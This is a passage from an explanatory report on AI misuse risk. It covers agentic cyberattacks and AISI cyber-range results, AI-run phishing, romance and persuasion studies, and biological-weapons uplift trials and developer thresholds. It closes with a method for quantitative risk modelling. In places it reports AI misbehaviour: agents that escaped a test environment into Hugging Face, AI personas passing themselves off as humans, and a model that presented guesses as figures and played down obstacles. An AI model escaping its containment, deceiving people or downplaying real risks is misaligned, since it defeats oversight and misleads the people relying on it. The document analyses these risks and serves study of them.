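| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Completed 6 of 10 attempts |

The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. But both ranges are small, undefended networks, and the attacker already has initial access when the test begins, as AISI states. The tests leave out the first break-in, which was most of what the Cairn operator's agents were trying to do, and any security staff who might notice the intruder and shut it out.

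Models that do worse on the range have still done damage outside it. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, got about as far on the 32 steps as Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 ran 13 of the 25 operations in Unit 42's November case, and two DeepSeek models ran the rest. An attacker can steal a company's membership list without taking over the whole company, and may need only one neglected website, so a model that would stall halfway through the range can still be useful.

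AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

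A typical run cost little for such a difficult target. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of tokens, which is also the estimated cost of breaking into one online shop with Cairn.

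AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so a malicious customer could not have got these results just by buying access to the models. AISI had also disabled some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The range had automated defences but nobody to respond to an alarm, and it contained no real users or cloud login services. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though still without login details. AISI kept the internet off throughout as a precaution against escapes like one that had happened in July. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* recounts how experimental OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face.

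Other features of the test may make the models look weaker than they are. AISI thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their performance. The simulated network may also be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a competent security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. Since open-weight models trail the best ones by about four to six months, he expected attackers to be able to download similarly capable models during 2027.

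### Known weaknesses, noisy attacks and missing losses

Most of the real attacks depended on weaknesses that defenders already know how to fix, such as poor passwords and outdated software. Unit 42 concluded from its November case that AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity. TrendAI described the work as "looking for unlocked doors". According to Khaama Press, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale.

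The Amazon case is an exception, since the agents there found a flaw that nobody had reported. Other exceptions may follow. Google counted 22 attacks on previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025, but its count covers attackers of every kind and doesn't show that agents caused the increase. A known flaw is just as useful to an attacker as a new one if the target hasn't fixed it, so the reliance on known flaws mainly helps organisations that keep their systems up to date.

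The attacks also tend to be noisy. Google's analysts wrote that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and the traffic and code they leave behind make them easier to detect. Agents also sometimes invent details, which makes them less reliable, so Google expects espionage groups that value secrecy to use them selectively, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. An extortionist or a card thief may not care about being noticed if the theft happens before anyone reacts. Google also expects the tools to become stealthier.

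Attackers' carelessness also affects the evidence. Fagerland, Amazon, TrendAI and Google all got their findings because attackers had left their own servers exposed, and Gambit reconstructed the campaign against retailers from an attacker's server. Researchers are therefore seeing the attackers who hide badly. More careful groups might be getting better results, or they might be using agents less because agents are easy to detect. We can't tell which from the published cases.

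Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, which is a reason for caution. Google, for example, announced a new AI security system in response to the threats it described. But these companies don't publish only alarming results. Unit 42 reported the 460 failures as well as the 10 breaches. Some confirmation also comes from the FBI, which has nothing to sell. According to Help Net Security, the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX, another open-source tool for running AI agents, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors.

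Public reports count break-ins and stolen records far more often than money lost or services interrupted. A breach of a product support page and a breach of a million membership records each count as one breach. Some of the logs also contain agents' claims of success, which researchers can't always check with the victims. Engadget mentions that some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an "AI-powered hack", but doesn't say how much of it an agent carried out.

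Even when access is real, the attacker still has to turn it into money. Stolen card records make this fairly straightforward, because a thief can sell them in bulk. Access to 100 assorted shops is harder to profit from. At the 20 hours per success assumed earlier, the Cairn operator would need roughly a working year to make money from the agents' three weeks of work.

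## What can agents do for fraudsters, and why does fraud matter to the argument?

A fraudster can get people to send him money without breaking into a network. He has to find promising targets, win their trust, get them to pay, and launder the money so that nobody can trace or recover it. Agents can now do most of the work in the first two steps. The last two still depend largely on people and on accounts that can receive money.

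### Finding victims

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up information such as a password. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same text, while spear phishing tailors the message to each target, which used to require someone to research each person.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested whether software could do this work at a German university with 7,741 employees. A program searched the web for each email address. Language models then turned the results into a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email. The researchers checked the emails before sending them and removed only four.

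| Type of email | People targeted | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by language models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that automated personalisation almost triples the click rate. That figure probably overstates the effect, because the personalised emails went only to people with information about them online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any. As a check, they also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have information online, and between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the subgroup and the email.

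The cost is more striking than the click rate. Each personalised email cost about $0.03, so at a 10% click rate each click cost about $0.30. The researcher who wrote emails by hand spent seven minutes on each and got about two clicks an hour. To match the $0.30 cost per click, the researcher would have had to work for roughly $0.60 an hour.

Real attackers might do better than this, because the researchers used small models on their own hardware and the staff knew a phishing exercise was coming. The university did let the emails past its spam filter, but this may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

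Stronger models may already write scam emails as well as experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. In the control group, 12% clicked on ordinary scam emails. The rate was 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for automated emails that a person had helped with. With about 25 people in each group, one click changes the rate by four percentage points, so the trial can't rule out a sizeable difference between the experts and the software. The same figures appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, so the models tested are now at least two years old.

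Neither trial measured theft. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a click is often not enough to compromise a computer, because security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads. The victim may also have to type a password into a convincing fake website.

Fraudsters also need accounts to send messages from, and agents may help supply them. In the November 2026 report that described exploit_agent, Google also described a contractor who was building a platform to manage more than 100,000 accounts. According to TechRadar, the platform used virtual phones and automated agents to run thousands of fake personas. Their purpose is unclear, and could have been propaganda or spam as easily as fraud. The platform is therefore better evidence that one person can run many fake personas than that anyone has lost money to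 them.

### Winning trust

Some frauds take weeks of conversation. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone online, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 fraud insiders, from trafficking survivors to money launderers. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff looked for victims and kept up the conversations. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages that they then pasted into the chat. But none reported that agents ran the long conversations alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was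 cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

The researchers then tested whether an agent could do the job. Each participant spent a week messaging two partners on WhatsApp. Participants believed both partners were human, but one was an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent kept its messages short, delayed its replies and made small typing errors. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% installed it when the agent asked and 18% when the human asked.

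The gap is large, but the trial was very small. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised scammers. They also recommended a puzzle app while the agent recommended a productivity app, so the difference in apps may explain some of the gap. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings.

By April 2026, somebody was running such conversations commercially. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio mixed in real gig workers, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make the live video calls and social media follows that Claude couldn't. (Scam compounds already use face-swapping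 software for short video calls, according to Gressel and colleagues, so this job may not stay human for long.)

The studio made money by charging users for messages and matches. Its agents only had to keep people talking, which is easier than persuading someone to empty a bank account. Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost.

### Persuading people to pay

The largest experiment on whether AI can persuade people to give up money involved a real charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

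In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The other 341, the control group, had a non-political conversation. On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more.

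Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two is better established. About four and a half months later, the researchers could not detect an effect of either conversation on a new donation, but this would matter little to a fraudster who needs only one payment.

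The setting was much more favorable to persuasion than a scam would be, because the charity was genuine, the money was a small windfall, and the participants had signed up for a study. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's advantage over debaters came mainly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters.

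An agent posing as a lonely stranger has to accept those limits, as the one in the romance-baiting trial did, or it will reveal that it is an AI, so it may persuade no better than a talented human. But a syndicate can run thousands of copies of the agent, and it would struggle to recruit that many champion debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

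Agents can also make phone calls. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested a voice agent on 240 people recruited online, and 52% gave it sensitive information. Even among people given the strongest warnings, 33% did. People may be less guarded in an experiment than they would be with their own bank details. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists three things that still hold such agents back: unconvincing personas, slow replies and limited access to the services that deliver calls and messages.

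### Collecting and laundering the money

In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, workers who have won a victim's trust hand the victim to a senior specialist. The specialist shows the victim fake profits, presses for larger investments and invents fees when the victim tries to withdraw money. Insiders considered this stage too important to automate because one clumsy message could waste weeks of work. Managers also arrange protection from local authorities and move the proceeds through long chains of transactions.

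In the 300-person operation, about 39 people handled these final steps along with management and technical work. If agents delivered ten times as many trusting victims, those 39 would become the bottleneck, much as cashing out limited the hacker in the earlier example.

Some criminals change the records a company uses to decide whom to pay, so they don't have to persuade anyone. In November 2026, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, warned that attackers using AI had altered business records and approvals at financial firms and payment providers. The firms' own systems then made the payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). A thief might once have needed a corrupt employee to approve such a payment.

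CERT-In did not disclose how much money the firms lost, and the term "AI-assisted" does not specify how many of the steps agents performed. The attackers also needed accounts they could use to receive the money. Neither the Indian cases nor the interviews with scam insiders include an example of agents laundering the proceeds by themselves.

### What fraud costs, and how much of it AI adds

People in the United States reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, according to a Federal Trade Commission release cited in *FraudBench* (2026), a test of how well banking agents resist fraud. The figure excludes other countries, other types of scams, and unreported losses.

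Reported losses also can't show how much AI contributed. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages, and in many scam compounds it would be both. Fraud was already growing before capable chatbots arrived. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI data showing that phishing reports more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

Uplift is the difference AI makes compared with the same criminals working without it, and even a perfect count of scams involving AI would not measure it. A syndicate that drafts its messages with ChatGPT might have stolen almost as much with a phrasebook and more forced labourers. To estimate uplift, researchers would need to compare the earnings of similar operations with and without agents. The phishing trials compared clicks this way, but nobody has published a comparison of earnings.

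### Volume without extinction

Fraud may be the clearest case of agents increasing the volume of crime, because emails that cost 3 cents each and millions of automated messages remove much of the labour that used to limit it. But more fraud does not lead to extinction, because society keeps the people, knowledge and institutions it needs to recover. Fraud ruins some victims, but most of the money passes to someone else.

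The $1 trillion of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise is nearly 290 times the losses to imposter scams that Americans reported for 2025. Even $1 trillion of fraud would not satisfy the premise, because the agents would be doing what the fraudsters told them to do, and such fraud would not bring humanity closer to permanent disempowerment.

Fraud could still contribute to existential risk indirectly, by paying for worse crimes. The evidence that it funds organised crime is strong. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, and the syndicates behind these scams also traffic people. But they earned this money mainly with human labour, so it is weak evidence of how much agents would add. Automation could even reduce the trafficking, if software became cheaper than forced labour. It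 is much more speculative that scam profits would lead to mass-casualty weapons, because the money would matter only if a group seeking such a weapon lacked money more than skill or materials.

Fraud might also weaken trust in identity and payments. There is good evidence that agents can fake the signs people rely on. Daters in the studio's apps couldn't tell which three-quarters of their matches were artificial, and the Indian payments went through normal approval procedures. There is much less evidence that people or banks have stopped trusting each other as a result. Fraud also depends on trust, so scams would become less profitable if people stopped believing strangers online.

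Banks can respond by checking identities in other ways, though this causes delay and inconvenience. The loss of trust would matter more in an emergency, when people may have to act on a message from a health agency or a government before they have time to verify it. That could make a disaster worse, but something other than fraud would have to cause it.

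## How much could agents help people seeking weapons of mass destruction?

Agents can commit fraud by sending messages and break into networks by running commands, but anyone who wants a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon also has to physically make one that works. Current AI models can do much of the reading and planning for a biology project, but there is far less evidence that they can get an untrained person through the laboratory work. Most published research on this question concerns biological weapons, and a smaller amount concerns chemical ones. Better information would probably help least with nuclear weapons, because they require materials that governments guard closely.

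### From intent to use

An attack requires someone who intends it, a plan, materials, a working weapon and a way to use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sorts the stages of a biological attack by what makes each one difficult. Planning is mostly a problem of information. Acquiring materials is a physical problem, and suppliers may check who is buying. Production depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising. Using the weapon brings further physical and operational problems.

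Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, then a 20% chance of getting what it needs, a 5% chance of producing a weapon and a 50% chance of using it successfully. Its overall chance of success is the product of these, or 0.25%. An agent that guaranteed a sound plan would raise the overall chance to 0.5%. An agent that instead raised the chance of producing a weapon from 5% to 50% would raise the overall chance to 2.5%.

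In practice the stages overlap, because a model that helps with the plan can also explain why an experiment went wrong. But Anterola and colleagues note that most existing tests measure knowledge and planning, and that researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with the later, more physical stages. A high test score is therefore weak evidence that a model would help with the stages where most attempts would probably fail.

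### Why information work comes first

When an agent writes a faulty program, it usually gets an error message within seconds and can try again for almost nothing, which is why the Cairn operator could keep going after so many failed break-ins. A laboratory experiment may take days to fail, use up materials and leave no clue about the cause, so making thousands of attempts is not an option. Someone also has to notice that a sample looks wrong, or that a careless movement has contaminated it.

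Automation could narrow this gap. Specialised design software already moves some biological work from the laboratory to the computer, and Anterola and colleagues expect AI to reach the physical stages through automated laboratories. The user of an agent that could control robotic equipment or hire a commercial laboratory would not need manual laboratory skills. But the user would still need access to the equipment, and staff at a hired laboratory could refuse the work, as human accomplices can.

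A small, harmless experiment gives some idea of how well agents can run a project of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, describes three runs in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Each protein had to bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 failed twice. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one run and none in the other, in which it produced nothing for the last eight hours. Three runs are too few to show how reliable either model is, and even the successful run produced only designs, which someone would still have to make and test.

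### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on physical work comes from a trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest of its kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience took part in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

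The tasks represented building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus used was harmless. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, and had to work out the methods themselves. The main measure was how many completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Share completing the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and AI |
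|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

This result was surprisingly poor, because the models of the time already beat experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can demonstrate manual techniques.

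AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

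### What a null result on a rare outcome can show

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the comparison considerably. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people in the internet group succeeded, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the odds had doubled, about 12% of the AI group, or nine or ten people, would have succeeded.

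To get more from the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to a bit more than a doubling, although the model put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. Because the researchers did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it is more tentative than a test planned in advance. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each task in the sequence would also be a mistake, because the same model estimated an uplift of only about 1.3 for all three core tasks together, again with a wide interval.

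The trial is good evidence that chatbots from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. With catastrophic weapons, even a small effect could matter. If AI raised one kind of attacker's chance of success from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, it would double the expected number of successful attacks by those attackers, but a trial with 153 people would have almost no chance of detecting the change.

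The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because it provided a working laboratory and the necessary materials, simplified some tasks and kept them separate. It was harder in other ways, because a real attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks and might be much more determined than a paid volunteer. Participants did every physical step themselves and used the models as advisers, so the trial measured how well models assist people more than how well they carry out delegated work.

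Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The evidence on those models comes mostly from their developers, who have tested them with written questions, computer tasks and planning exercises.

### Developers' thresholds

The largest AI companies have set thresholds for dangerous abilities and promise stronger protections when a model reaches one. Anthropic calls its two chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. The table gives simplified versions of the main companies' thresholds, based on Anterola and colleagues and on Anthropic's more recent system cards.

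| Developer | Known weapons, less skilled users | New weapons, expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them. Anthropic has treated leading models as having this ability since May 2025. | CB-2: the model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not. |
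| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help. OpenAI treated GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as High. | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without human intervention. OpenAI presented its tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling this out. |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm. Google judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro did not. | No published threshold. |

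As a precaution, a company may treat a model as if it had crossed a threshold without being sure that the model has the ability. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether its models have reached CB-1, but it has applied the same caution to less powerful models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5.

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not reach the upper threshold, CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success.

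Its strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Every team used the model, though, so nobody could measure how well the non-specialists would have done without it.

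Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports a slightly different result from a similar exercise. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, although the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Specialists were better at spotting technical problems that the model missed. Together, the two exercises suggest that a model can make up for a lot of missing specialist knowledge, at least in writing plans.

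Exercises about weapons exposed more of the models' weaknesses. Five teams used Mythos 5 to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Mythos 5.1 presented guesses as figures, made errors of scale and reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. People who knew how to question the model caught its mistakes more often, while others built on them. Novices therefore probably get less help from the same model, as Hong and colleagues also suspected. Anthropic reached a similar view of an older model, Claude Sonnet 5. It judged that the model's help would be limited for people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it would help those who already had expertise.

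### How far to trust these judgements

The developers made all these assessments themselves, and the assessments leave a lot of room for interpretation. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1, for example, two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a zero, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could not test in a laboratory whether the biological designs Mythos 5 produced before its release would work.

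Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. In April 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" capable teams make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded that, read literally, many models already gave significant help with new weapons, and it expected to revise the wording. By June, the threshold was whether a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist. The newer wording may describe the danger better, but a model that falls short of it can still be very useful to a weapons programme.

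Outside reviewers working from the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not reach CB-2. But in *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, they criticised Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for reporting no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. They also suspected that one automated test gave the model too little computing power to show its full ability.

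Developers can also make mistakes applying their own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The lapse shows that a company can believe a safeguard is in place when part of its traffic bypasses it, though it doesn't show that any contractor sought a weapon.

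### Lone actors, groups and states

Anthropic found that unnamed people had tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to a report by the radio station WDBO on a review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Such research can have legitimate purposes, so the people who tried were not necessarily planning an attack.

A lone novice lacks knowledge, practical skill, equipment and materials. Delegating the planning to an agent makes up only for the missing knowledge, and the Cambridge trial suggests that a lack of practical skill would stop most novices even in a fully equipped laboratory. A robotic or hired laboratory could change this if the novice could get access to one without raising suspicion.

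Unlike a novice, a trained scientist acting alone may already have the practical skill and a place to work, and lack only knowledge from neighbouring fields and colleagues willing to help. The biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of two out of four, which meant that it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in adjacent fields. An agent might remove such a scientist's need to involve anyone else. There are far fewer such scientists than novices, which limits the danger but doesn't remove it.

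An organised group can buy equipment and divide the labour, but it may struggle to recruit a specialist, and every attempt risks exposure. Delegating work to agents comes closest to removing this obstacle for a group that has money and some scientific training but lacks a particular speciality. Anthropic had this kind of team in mind when it said that Mythos 5 could increase the chances of success. The group would still have to make the weapon, and an undetected error in the plan could waste months of work.

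Most states capable of a serious weapons programme already have laboratories and scientists. Their main obstacles are more likely to be political, such as fear of retaliation or discovery, and an agent does little to remove these. An agent could speed up an existing programme, or help with new weapons for which even a state has too few specialists. A state may also be able to get around a developer's safeguards. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model, though it did not believe that states were prioritising this.

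## How is a step-by-step quantitative model of misuse built?

Analysts can estimate a group's chance of success by multiplying its chances at each step, both for biological attacks and for any other misuse that breaks down into steps. If they also estimate how many people will try, how often, and how much damage each success will do, they can calculate the expected harm per year, which is the average over many similar years.

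Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way of doing this that borrows from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage risks from AI. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Build the chain of events that leads to harm in each scenario.
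3. Estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers gain nothing significant from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how much a system with those abilities would change each number in the chain.
6. Combine the experts' estimates, and their uncertainty, into a range for the total harm.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

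Most of the thresholds that AI developers have set for weapons are based on what a model can do, not on how much harm would probably follow. By contrast, US aviation regulators limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. Enforcing a similar limit on AI misuse would require an estimate of the harm.

### Four factors

Murray and colleagues calculate the risk in each scenario from four factors:

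expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose that criminal gangs are locking the records of small clinics and demanding ransoms. All the numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 150 | 1.5-fold |
| Attempts per gang per year | 10 | 40 | 4-fold |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5-fold |
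| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2-fold |
| Expected annual harm | $20 million | $216 million | 10.8-fold |

Without AI, the gangs make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 20 times, which costs the clinics $20 million. With AI, they make 6,000 attempts, succeed 180 times and cause $216 million of damage. The uplift is 10.8-fold, or an extra $196 million a year. It is this large because the increases in the four factors multiply, even though three of the factors rise by half or less.

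Money is a convenient unit for measuring the harm from cyberattacks, but it is a poor measure of the harm to patients when a clinic loses their records. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues propose counting casualties instead.

### Choosing scenarios

A scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, the categories suggested by Murray and colleagues would produce 560 combinations, far too many to model. They drop the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour attacks that have been common or that AI seems likely to help with.

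The nine scenarios in the cyber report range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Some come in pairs. For example, criminals extort small companies in one scenario and similar criminals extort large ones in another, so that the researchers can see whether AI would help attackers move on to bigger targets.

Choosing scenarios this way favours familiar kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues think this may be justified because new kinds of attack probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This preference is harder to justify for rare catastrophes. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium plant, the baseline number of actors and attempts is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Analysts would have to estimate the new risk directly, without a historical rate.

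### Building the chain

Murray and colleagues choose the steps for each cyber scenario from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. They include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack and no other step already covers that failure.

The researchers sometimes give preparatory steps a success rate of 100%, because failed preparation reduces the number of attempts. For example, a gang that never finishes writing its malware never launches an attack. They then let the quality of the preparation affect the later steps.

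Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where attackers get stuck. But an expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins. If the analysts ask only about five particular ways in, the estimate leaves out whatever the expert knows about a sixth. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so the combined result may not describe any attack that could really happen.

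The clinic example has three steps. A gang has to get into the clinic's network, take control of the machines that hold its records, and lock the records before anyone stops it.

### Multiplying steps that depend on one another

The chain multiplies conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith's six premises do:

P(success) = P(get in) × P(take control | got in) × P(lock records | got in and took control)

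The vertical bar means "given that". Without AI, the probability that an attempt locks the records is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02. Of 1,000 attempts, 400 get in, 100 of those take control, and 20 of those lock the records. With AI, the probability is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03.

It would be a mistake to replace these conditional probabilities with each step's average success rate across all clinics. Suppose half the clinics are neglected and half are well run. Gangs get into 70% of the neglected ones and 10% of the well-run ones, an average of 40%. Once inside, they could take control of 50% of the neglected clinics and 10% of the well-run ones, an average of 30%. Multiplying the averages gives 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. But most of the clinics they get into are neglected ones, where taking control is also easier. The correct figure is:

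0.5 × (0.7 × 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 18%

So the chance of taking control once a gang has got in is 0.18 ÷ 0.4, or 45%, and using 30% would undercount successful takeovers by a third. Dependence can also lower the chance of the next step below its average, for example if breaking in usually sets off an alarm.

Using one AI model for every step also links the steps' chances of success, because a model that is good at breaking in will probably be good at moving around inside. Murray and colleagues deal with part of this by asking experts to estimate the chance of success at each step for a model of a stated ability, assuming that the previous step succeeded. This assumption is usually enough when every step is essential, because a gang that has taken control must already have got in.

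The three steps in the clinic example follow the AND rule, which applies when an attacker has to complete every step. Murray and colleagues use two other rules for parts of an attack that have alternatives.

The OR rule applies when an attacker can try several routes and needs only one to work. If phishing gets a gang into 20% of clinics and exploiting a software flaw gets it into 25%, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

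1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.4

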